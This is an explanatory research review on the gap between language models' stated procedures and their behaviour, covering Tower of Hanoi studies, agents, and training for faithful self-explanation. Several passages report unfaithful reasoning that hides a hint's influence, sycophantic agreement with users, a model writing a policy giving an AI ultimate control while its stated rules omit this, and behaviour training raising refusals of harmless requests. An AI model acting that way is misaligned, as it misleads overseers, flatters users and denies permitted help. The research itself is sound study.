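Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. But they measured the gap in the 27B model, which they didn't train, and after training they reported rewards and choices, not whether the choices followed the model's calculations. A model can make better choices without following its stated rule more closely. For example, in another experiment they fine-tuned Gemma on games played by a UCB program, once with the program's calculations and once with only its choices. Both versions did about as well as UCB itself, so the model could learn to choose well without stating any procedure.

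### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the bandit problem, the prompt lists every earlier press and reward, but a model that writes out a complete solution to the Tower of Hanoi has to keep track of where the disks are on its own. In this puzzle, the player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

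The textbook procedure for *n* disks is to move the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

moves = 2ⁿ − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave the puzzle to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version almost every time, but models began to fail at around eight disks, and beyond a certain number accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. When the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

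The result surprised the researchers because following an algorithm should take much less work than finding one. But the puzzle is famous, so the models may have already known the algorithm. If so, the hint gave them nothing new, and the experiment suggests that finding the method was not the obstacle.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, attributes the collapse to the test's format. Each move takes about 10 tokens to list, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks but not 13. However, the collapse came much earlier, at around eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

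Stopping early would explain incomplete solutions but not wrong moves. In the Apple study, Claude typically made its first error around move 100 of the ten-disk puzzle. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested the puzzle with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, which had to give the whole solution in one reply. They again managed only about seven or eight disks, even though every reply fit within the output limit. This also counts against the limit as an explanation for the failures.

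Lawsen was right about another puzzle in the Apple study, in which pairs of people have to cross a river. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers scored the models as failing it. This doesn't affect the Hanoi results, but those come from 2025 models and don't show whether or where newer models would fail.

### Is the gap built into the architecture?

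Zhang argues that the gap is a consequence of how language models work. Part of the evidence is that two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, said 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude justified this by saying that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which would make 9.9 larger. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. GPT-4o mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet when asked how to compare decimals in general, Claude used the same two numbers as its example and compared them correctly.

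Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to three features of language models:

- A token's internal representation is a kind of average over all the contexts in which the token appears, so numbers never get a purely mathematical meaning.
- The MLPs that have to produce the result of a calculation can only approximate exact operations.
- Training to predict the next token teaches a model to describe procedures and to carry them out as separate patterns, with nothing to make one guide the other.

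The decimal example is good evidence of a contradiction but weak evidence of an architectural limit. Claude compared the numbers correctly in one conversation and incorrectly in another with the same architecture and weights, so the error depended on the context. The claim about exact operations also fits poorly with the results of Quirke and colleagues, who trained small models with the same basic design as large ones. Some of these models added almost without error, although their numbers had at most 15 digits.

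The evidence for separate patterns relies partly on t-SNE, which reduces data with thousands of dimensions to a two-dimensional picture. Zhang acknowledges that such pictures may miss relevant structure. Even if a model does use separate parts for describing and calculating, the two need not contradict each other, as the results for Qwen3-8B showed.

Zhang also limits the analysis to models that use no tools and no written reasoning. This limit matters because, according to a theoretical result the paper cites, a transformer (the standard design for language models) that writes out *T* intermediate steps can in principle solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve. Zhang regards written reasoning as a workaround that leaves the underlying limit in place, but a workaround that succeeds is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model will carry out a procedure. Zhang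 expects reasoning models to face similar limits but leaves this for others to test.

### From 5 steps to 95

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, tested models on procedures that they can't have memorized. Each prompt contains two numbers and a list of randomly generated steps, and the model has to return the final value. With the inputs 2 and 4, a five-step procedure might go like this:

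S₁ = 2, S₂ = 4

S₃ = S₁ + S₂ = 6

S₄ = S₃ − S₂ = 2

S₅ = S₄ / S₂ = 0.5

S₆ = S₅ × S₃ = 3

S₇ = S₆ − S₄ = 1

The study covers 15 open models and 55,000 problems, in which the model sees the instructions but not the results. On average, the models' first answers were right 63% of the time when the procedure had 5 steps and 20% of the time when it had 95. Even the largest model, Kimi K2.5, with 1.1 trillion parameters, was among the six whose accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points.

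Much of the decline came from models that didn't finish. As the procedures got longer, more replies had fewer steps than the procedure, and the share of replies with a readable final answer fell by about 25 points. Missing answers could therefore account for more than half of the 43-point drop.

Some of the problems also required difficult arithmetic in addition to following steps. Repeated multiplication can produce numbers with nearly 200 digits, and an answer had to be correct to three decimal places. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The decline shows that models are unreliable at carrying out long procedures without tools, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lost track of the steps. Panda and colleagues did not test any commercial frontier models.

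### A strategy on paper

A newer model may be better at carrying out what it knows without being better at everything. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, on questions about Hotelling's model of competition, in which two firms choose where to open and then set their prices. If the inconvenience to customers grows with the square of the distance they travel, the firms do best far apart, because competing side by side would drive their prices down.

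The models answered written problems rather than running a café or playing against anyone. For three of these problems, GPT-5.2 judged separately whether the answer identified the right principle and whether it carried out the reasoning correctly. One problem asks the model to infer a rival's costs from its prices. An alternative prompt told the model to state its principles, then make predictions, and then decide. The table converts Singh's percentages into counts out of 27 answers.

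| | Right principle | Right execution | Right principle, wrong execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary prompt | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, separate stages | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini, separate stages | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Separate stages narrowed the gap for GPT-5-mini but didn't close it, and with so few answers even the reduction is uncertain. Singh concludes that the gap fully closed because 7 answers had the right principle and 7 had the right execution, but these were not the same 7 answers. If the last column counts what its figures suggest, 4 of the 7 answers with the right principle still went wrong in execution. The totals also became equal partly because fewer answers stated the right principle.

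Another question asked the models to work out from sales data whether the nuisance of walking grows with distance or with the square of distance. GPT-5-mini scored 4.2 out of 10, while the older GPT-4.1-mini scored 8.6. GPT-5-mini received a higher mark for its reasoning than for its conclusions, and Singh reports that it carried out the right analysis and then chose the wrong category.

### Walking into a wall

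An agent, a model that acts in an environment step by step, can fail because it is wrong about its situation or because it doesn't act on what it knows. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these causes. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal, and showed it the whole grid before every move.

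The researchers used probes to estimate where the model's activations placed it on the grid, and inferred from its past moves how much it valued each position. They then compared the move it made with the best move given those estimates:

belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is in a cell where going up is worth 3, and a 20% chance that it is in one where going up is worth 1. Going up then has an expected value of 2.6. Suppose also that going left has an expected value of 1.6 and that no move is better than going up. If the model goes left, the gap is 1.

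The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The probes identified the model's exact cell 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% after it, so reasoning did not help by making the model's position clearer in a way the probes could detect.

These figures depend on a rough estimate of the model's values. The inferred values correctly predicted only 29% of its immediate moves and 45% of its moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

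A simpler result doesn't depend on the inferred values. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered in a separate prompt that the way was blocked. The researchers picked these cases from the model's failures, so the cases show that the mismatch occurs but not how often. The model may also have worked out that the way was blocked only when asked, much as small models can compute a sum without using the result to check an answer.

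The written reasoning strongly influenced the model's moves. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence that named the model's second choice as the correct move. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 70%, it switched every time. Even at 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases, whereas a neutral sentence rarely changed the move. Written reasoning can therefore influence an agent's actions, but a single wrong conclusion in it may be enough to make the agent ignore facts it could report correctly. Gemma's press of the green button would fit this pattern.

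### Slips, lost positions and habits

Small slips add up over a long procedure. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, its chance of writing *T* tokens without an error is

P(no error) = pᵀ

If *p* is 99.9% and each move takes 10 tokens, a model would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. Accuracy can therefore collapse as disks are added, even if the model is equally reliable at every step. The assumption that models don't correct themselves is also realistic for Panda and colleagues' procedures, where counting any later answer as well as the first raised average accuracy by only 0.03 points.

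But a constant rate of slips doesn't fit all the results. With a constant rate, the first error would come at about the same move in a longer puzzle, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues also found that models wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, so the rate of slips may have risen. In the arithmetic procedures, accuracy fell more slowly than a constant rate predicts. If each step had the same chance of error, 63% accuracy over 5 steps would imply about 0.02% over 95 steps, but the average was 20%. That average probably combines models and problems with very different error rates.

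A model can also lose track of the current state. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B tried to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. Its first 22 moves were correct, but it then put disk 5 on a peg that already held the smaller disk 3. It made 40 more moves and said after move 63 that it had finished. Seven disks need 127 moves, while six need 63. The model may have been reproducing the pattern of a familiar solution without checking it against the position of the disks.

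In the arithmetic procedures, average accuracy fell by about 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the most recent ones. Even when a model has written out its results, it still has to find the right ones. *LEAD* (2026) separates such errors from bad decisions by having models write both the move and the resulting position at every step. A model has failed to follow the strategy if it makes a wrong move from a correctly recorded position, and has lost track of the position if it makes a correct move but records the new position incorrectly.

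Gemma ignored the untried buttons even though it had just written down their values, so neither slips nor lost positions can explain its choice. A habit that overrides the plan is a more plausible explanation. In one test, Schmied and colleagues repeated a single press up to 100 times in the game's history. The 2B model then chose that button 96% of the time. They attribute this to the model having learned to imitate text. The 27B model chose the repeated button only 14% of the time, but it still had a habit of preferring buttons that had already given a reward. "Habit" only describes this behaviour, and Schmied and colleagues don't identify what inside the model causes it.

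### Leaving the execution to a program

If slips and lost positions are the problem, a model can avoid them by writing a program. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. The solution has 32,767 moves, far more than the models could have listed. The models wrote the function with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

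Lawsen takes this as evidence that the models' reasoning was intact. It shows that they could state the procedure precisely enough for a computer to follow, but the computer makes the moves. The experiment supports the view that the models knew the procedure, but it doesn't show whether they could have carried it out themselves. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it.

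In practice, it often doesn't matter whether a model carries out the steps itself or has a program do it. The answer key for the 95-step procedures comes from a short program that calculates the result of each line, and a model that can run code could use a similar program. Such a model should therefore not fail at these tasks just because they are long. Code would help less with choosing buttons, because Gemma's calculations already pointed to the right button in most cases. Gemma would still have had to choose a button if a program had printed the same values.

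## Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Gemma stated a rule for choosing buttons and then didn't follow it. Training could fix such an inconsistency by changing the model's behaviour or the rule it states. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can do either.

Most training scores each response separately, so a model may get a good score for promising to refuse discriminatory requests even if it breaks that promise in another conversation. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) trace several familiar failures to this practice. For example, a model that flatters its users may give each of them a reasonable answer, so people can only notice the flattery by comparing the answers it gives to users with different opinions.

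### How Self-CTRL works

Self-CTRL compares an explanation of how the model handles a class of requests with its behaviour on one request from that class. When the aim is to improve the explanations, one round of training goes like this:

1. The model responds to a specific request, such as one for an argument that non-Western thinkers should be ignored.
2. In separate conversations, it writes several explanations of how it handles requests that involve discrimination. It can't see its response to the specific request.
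3. A scoring function, φ, rates how well each explanation predicts the response.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the explanations with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.

To improve behaviour instead, the model writes several responses, and φ rates how well each one fits a single explanation. Training minimizes a mixture of two losses:

explanation loss = −average of (log P(explanation) × φ)

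behaviour loss = −average of (log P(response) × φ)

total loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

If λ is 0, training changes only the explanations, and if it is 1, only the behaviour. Suppose a model's explanation predicts that it will refuse a request, but the model complies. Explanation training would change the explanation to allow compliance, while behaviour training would make the model refuse. Self-CTRL learns from pairs of explanations and behaviour that disagree as well as those that agree, whereas consistency fine-tuning trains the model to imitate only the pairs that agree.

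### Coins with a hidden bias

The score is easiest to define when the explanation is a number. Pres and colleagues invented 100 coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write out 100 flips of any coin they named. The explanation was a short Python function that returned the coin's probability of heads. The model learned about the coins in three different ways:

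| Coins | Trained on flips | Trained to state the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 supervised | yes | yes, from the true values |
| 40 experimental | yes | only through Self-CTRL |
| 10 held-out | yes | no |

For the experimental coins, φ is the average log-probability of the model's own flips under the bias it stated:

φ = (h × ln p + t × ln(1 − p)) / (h + t)

Here *h* and *t* are the numbers of heads and tails, and *p* is the stated probability of heads. If the model writes 70 heads and 30 tails, stating 0.7 scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.9 scores −0.76. The score is always highest when *p* equals the share of heads the model produced, so the training doesn't require the true bias. An additional penalty discouraged the model from changing its flips to suit its explanations.

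The researchers measured agreement with R², which compares the model's errors with those of someone who states the average bias for every coin:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect set of statements scores 1, and always stating the average scores 0. Before Self-CTRL, the model's statements about the experimental coins scored −0.23 against its own flips, which is worse than always stating the average. After Self-CTRL, they scored 0.65. On the held-out coins, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, even though the model was never rewarded for describing them.

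For comparison, the team trained another model on the true biases of all 90 other coins. It scored 0.62 on the held-out coins, about the same as Self-CTRL. The reward therefore seems to have been a good substitute for the 40 missing labels. But with only ten held-out coins and a single training run, chance could have affected the scores a lot. An R² of 0.64 still means a typical error of about 0.15, so the model might describe a fair coin as landing heads 65% of the time.

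Earlier experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 left it unclear whether the models' statements described a coin's true bias or the models' own behaviour. Self-CTRL explicitly rewards statements that match the model's behaviour. In this case the behaviour was close to the true biases, and the statements about held-out coins matched the true biases (0.63) almost as well as they matched the behaviour.

### Rules for refusing requests

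In the second experiment, the same model had to explain when it refuses requests. Pres and colleagues took requests that test a model's safety rules, sorted them into ten categories, such as privacy and stereotypes, and trained the model on 756 requests from eight of the categories. For each category, the model had to state in two or three sentences what it would not write, what it would write and under what conditions.

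No formula can determine whether a response fits such a rule, so the researchers used a jury of eight copies of the original Llama model. They instructed the copies to take different moral positions, such as favouring the greatest overall well-being or rejecting that view. Each juror judged whether the response followed the rule, and φ was the average of their scores.

To test the result, the team had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each rule and write new requests that Llama should refuse or accept if the rule was accurate. Before training, Llama refused 36% of the requests it should have refused under the rules. After explanation training, it refused 92% of them and still accepted 99% of those it should have accepted. Behaviour training raised the refusal rate only to 62%.

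Gemini also predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. The table gives the simulatability gain, calculated with the formula Mayne and colleagues use, and the accuracies it implies.

| | Accuracy without the rule | Gain from the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | −0.09 | about 71% |
| Explanation training | 73% | 0.81 | about 95% |
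| Behaviour training | 79% | −0.29 | about 72% |

The untrained model's rules were slightly misleading, but the rules it wrote after explanation training removed most of Gemini's errors. Behaviour training made the model easier to predict without its rules, but its rules were still misleading. Pres and colleagues suggest that a model trying to satisfy a vague rule behaves more cautiously in general, which an observer would expect even without the rule.

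Behaviour training reduced the model's failures on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. Training both sides together reduced failures to 3.5% and kept most of the gain from the rule (0.66). Behaviour training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The researchers describe this as a small shift, but many users would notice it. The rule may not have been essential, because a version of the training in which the judge received only the response, without the rule, did slightly better when Gemini wrote the test requests.

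### Could a vague rule earn the reward?

In early attempts to reward explanations that predict behaviour, models often ended up claiming to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which fits almost any response. A model that refused every request and said so would also be perfectly consistent. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency with a second objective.

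The demand for specific conditions was meant to exclude vague rules, and so was the jury, since jurors with opposing views are less likely to agree that a vague rule fits. During behaviour training, a further judge also scored whether the model engaged with the request or had a good reason under its rule to refuse:

reward = jury score + 0.4 × engagement score

These measures did not eliminate the problem, because a rule can be specific and still have little to do with the request. In one example, a user wants a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects come first. The untrained model wrote that it wouldn't reveal details of its inner workings, then wrote the policy, and no juror approved. After explanation training, its rule for requests about human control over AI was not to give instructions for hacking credit cards, suicide or physical harm. It still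 wrote the policy, and all eight jurors approved, even though their instructions were to reject irrelevant rules.

Pres and colleagues present several such cases, where explanation training narrowed the model's stated rule to extreme harms. The new rules are arguably more honest, because the model no longer claims limits that it doesn't follow. But a reader would have to infer from what the rules leave out that the model will write such a policy.

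Narrow rules also make the rise from 36% to 92% less impressive. If a rule excludes instructions for identity theft, Gemini will write requests about identity theft, which a safety-trained model would probably refuse whatever its stated rule. The borderline requests are a better test because they don't depend on the rule. But much of the gain on those requests could still come from the rules indicating that the model is more permissive than Gemini would otherwise predict. The researchers could check this by giving Gemini the same sentence for every category, such as "this model complies unless the harm is extreme", and measuring how much of the gain remains.

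Ideally, each juror would have predicted the response from the rule. When Pres and colleagues tried this, the small jurors' predictions varied too little to be useful and tended to reflect the jurors' own preferences. The final version therefore asked jurors an easier question, whether the response complied with the rule. The researchers regard this as the method's biggest limitation.

The training data has to include refusals too. When the team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused, the jurors were nearly unanimous from the start. Consistency rose, but the rules became only slightly more predictive, because vague and precise rules fit equally well when a model always complies.

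Training can still work when the score is noisy. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B was trained on explanations that matched its current behaviour only some of the time. When at least 70% of these were correct, the model's explanations kept up with its behaviour as that behaviour changed, but at 60% or less they collapsed. The wrong explanations were random, however, whereas a lenient jury errs in the same direction every time.

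### Explaining surprising behaviour

Refusals are easy to classify, and the researchers chose the topics in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked a surprising behaviour and ran 5 to 15 experiments to find its cause. In each experiment, the agent edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. A separate model then judged how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

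In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). This function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the two values *a* and *b*, Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

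In another case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its written reasoning it said it did so because the show was popular. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it only 4 times out of 30. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the far right and praised their quality made a similar mistake.

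#### Predicting the effect of an edit

The researchers used these investigations to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B in two ways. In the first, they showed the model its own conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15.

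Both models became much better at predicting their own behaviour, including on conversations from a source they had not trained on. They were about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without any special training. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A model can evidently learn to predict itself from examples, as an outside observer can, so the improvement doesn't show that the models were examining themselves.

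#### Explaining the cause

The second kind of training would be more useful because it asked the models to explain a behaviour in their own words, which can reveal a cause that the reader hadn't thought to ask about. The models learned to write reports like the agent's, listing causes and the experiments that supported them. The team then tested the models on disputes from Reddit in which the user had added an opinion about who was at fault. The table shows how often the models' explanations named this opinion as a cause.

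| Model | When the opinion had changed the answer | When it had made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% |

The smaller model had learned to attribute answers to the user's opinion, but not to recognize when the opinion had affected them. The larger model did better. When the researchers included exam questions with planted hints, the larger model's overall accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above the 64% for Opus 4.8.

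In the main test, five other models (the simulators), ranging from the small Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, had to predict the effect of new edits with or without the explanation. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of the simulators. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest less accurate, because these explanations described specific effects confidently and were often wrong.

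Karvonen and colleagues caution that this test may understate what the models learned, because the conversations were long and an accurate explanation might not mention the edit. In cases with one clear cause, such as a particular phrase, the trained models named that cause more often than the untrained ones. But the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test, so the researchers treat this result as preliminary.

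### Planted hints and patient records

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, got much better results with planted hints. They added hints to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and had a simulator read the model's reasoning and predict how the model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence accurately. Training then made successful reasoning more likely and misleading reasoning less likely.

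They measured the result with a score that punishes both missed influences and false alarms:

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of other cases cleared)

For gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four sets of questions. On the set that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of real influences before training and 87% afterwards. False alarms occurred in fewer than 3% of cases, so the model had not simply learned to mention the hint every time.

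In one example, a user had eaten her husband's last donut and asked whether that was morally unacceptable, adding that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model wrote that it was a minor matter and agreed with her. After training, it still agreed with her, but only after reasoning that eating the donut was unacceptable and writing that it would adjust its response to fit her view.

The method achieved much less without planted hints. When Hase and Potts asked ordinary related questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, as in Self-CTRL's behaviour training, and not because the explanations improved. Training on hints did not transfer to ordinary questions, and it hardly helped even with hints that argued against an option. The score for those hints rose from 53 to 57,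 while the score for hints in favour of an option rose from 34 to 72.

In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations helped observers without any special training. The average gain ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes cases. Each follow-up case differed from the original in at most two details. Random variation in the answers could explain only part of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, the average gain was 35.6%, but an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%.

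### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. A patient record has a handful of details and two possible answers, so an explanation that names the one or two details that mattered will often predict what happens when they change. A long conversation contains many possible causes, and the surprising behaviour may depend on a single word. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is why their results were less positive than those of Mayne and colleagues. It would also explain why Hase and Potts did so well with hints, which give the model one obvious cause to report.

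The effect of an explanation also depends on the observer's ability. In their experiment with everyday questions, Hong and Roth found that explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 31 points but a stronger judge's by only 15. The stronger judge predicted more answers correctly without help, so its accuracy had less room to improve. A wrong explanation could also lower its accuracy more, which fits the pattern that Karvonen and colleagues found.

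Some simulators may not need the explanation because they can do the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a simulator that always gave the right answer would have scored 50%. Simulators given only the task and the possible labels scored over 70% on several datasets, which means they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

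Hiding the labels behind names such as "Class_1" did not solve this. The highest-scoring explanations then revealed which label each name stood for, and contained no information about how the classifier worked.

An explanation can also help a judge predict a model's answers by supplying information about the task rather than about the model. In a later study of reading comprehension, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave an AI judge the reasoning that Llama 3 8B had written before its answer. This improved the judge's predictions of Llama's next answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the improvement was therefore not specific to Llama. Explanations that Llama wrote after answering improved the judge's predictions by only 3.2 points.

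The kind of training may also matter, although none of these studies isolates its effect. Self-CTRL and the method of Hase and Potts test each explanation against the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained their models to imitate reports, which often contained exact percentages from experiments. A model imitating such a report must give causes and figures without having run any experiments, which could teach it to sound certain when it is guessing. Using Self-CTRL's reward on the same investigations would show whether this is the problem, because it would penalize confident explanations that made false predictions.

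### Correct predictions from a false explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation that it carries the 1 predicts its correct sums perfectly, so Self-CTRL would give it the maximum score. An accurate description of the rough and exact pathways couldn't score higher. It might score lower, because a simulator could easily make a mistake when combining "something near 92" with a last digit of 5, in which case training would favour the false explanation.

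More test questions would not solve this problem. If two models always give the same answers, the explanation "I carried the 1" must get the same score for both, even if it is true of only one of them. It is true, for example, of a small model trained by Quirke and colleagues.

Predicting a model's behaviour is not enough to explain its reasoning, because models can reach the same answer in different ways, as they do when adding. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out in 2020 that much work on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses this assumption and adds that it is hard to apply even to a single model, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt at different times.

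*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes an example in which the philosopher Carl Craver makes the same point with a slide rule. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths on logarithmic scales, so the length for 3 plus the length for 4 gives the length for 12. It therefore predicts the answers of a person who multiplies correctly, but most people don't multiply that way.

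Mistakes provide some evidence about the mechanism, but a good model makes few of them. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of sums below 100 right, so the claim that it adds in columns would correctly predict at least 9,800 of 10,000 answers. Training could improve the explanation's predictions only on the remaining 200, and a list of the sums the model tends to get wrong would predict those errors without describing how it adds.

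The coin experiment's score has a similar flaw because it counts heads and tails but ignores their order. A model that strictly alternated heads and tails would get full marks for stating a probability of 0.5, even though its flips were not random.

More detailed explanations leave the same problem at a smaller scale. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that specifying the steps of a process doesn't determine how a model carries out each one. Written column addition, for example, doesn't show how a model adds each pair of digits.

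An explanation can also predict an answer but omit one of its causes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that written reasoning may give an observer enough to reproduce the answer but leave out a hint that influenced it, and argues that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than false. Conversely, a faithful explanation can be of little use for prediction. A complete list of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B would describe its arithmetic far better than "I carried the 1", but few observers could use it to work out a sum.

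For many purposes, an explanation only needs to predict behaviour. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that explains that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If this explanation is accurate, an auditor can use it to predict which harmful requests the model will accept, regardless of the model's internal computation. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not internal computation. Hase and Potts are more ambitious and want written reasoning to reflect the model's underlying reasoning process. Their test can provide evidence that it does, but can't establish it.

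The distinction matters in practice when a model faces requests unlike any in the tests. Two explanations that fit all the observed behaviour can then make different predictions, and the one that describes the mechanism predicts better. Pres and colleagues did not test their trained explanations on requests designed to make them fail, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour. To reward a model for describing its mechanism, researchers would have to score its explanations against measurements of its internals.

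## Training models to describe their own internals

Interpretability tools can provide such measurements in bulk. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used them to establish many thousands of facts about the inside of a model, then fine-tuned a copy of the model to state those facts. They call the original model the target and the trained copy the explainer. The explainer learns to make the tool's answer more probable:

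loss = −average of log P(tool's answer | question)

Self-CTRL, by contrast, has no correct explanation to imitate and scores whatever the model writes.

### Three kinds of question

For some questions, the explainer had to describe what a feature responds to. The researchers took features of Llama 3.1 8B from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the activations at each layer into about 131,000 features. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features that a language model labelled after seeing text that activates them. A feature is a list of numbers, so the researchers inserted it into the explainer's prompt where a token's list of numbers would go.

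Other questions are about the effect of activation patching. Given "Paris is the capital of" and a few possible replies, the target answers "France". The researchers then replace its activations at one token, across a block of layers, with an average taken from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer must predict whether the answer will change, and to what (for example, "Italy"). The researchers get the correct answer by doing the patching.

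The remaining questions are about how the target would respond without part of its input. The target gets an exam question with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B", and the explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint. This concerns the target's behaviour more than its internals, since anyone who can run the target twice can find out.

### How well Llama described its features

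The table shows how well different explainers described features of Llama 3.1 8B that they had not trained on. For the label score, GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description matched Neuronpedia's. For the prediction scores, another model read the description and predicted which tokens would activate the feature. Each prediction score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activity, multiplied by 100. The last column shows results from the same test on whole activations, which the explainers had never trained on.

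| Explainer | Label score | Prediction, features | Prediction, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its description, so it shows how far memorizing can get. Llama did much better than this, and must have learned something that carries over to new features. On whole activations, however, the untrained model already scored 43.3, so training added only about six points. (The untrained scores are somewhat generous, because they count the best of five attempts.)

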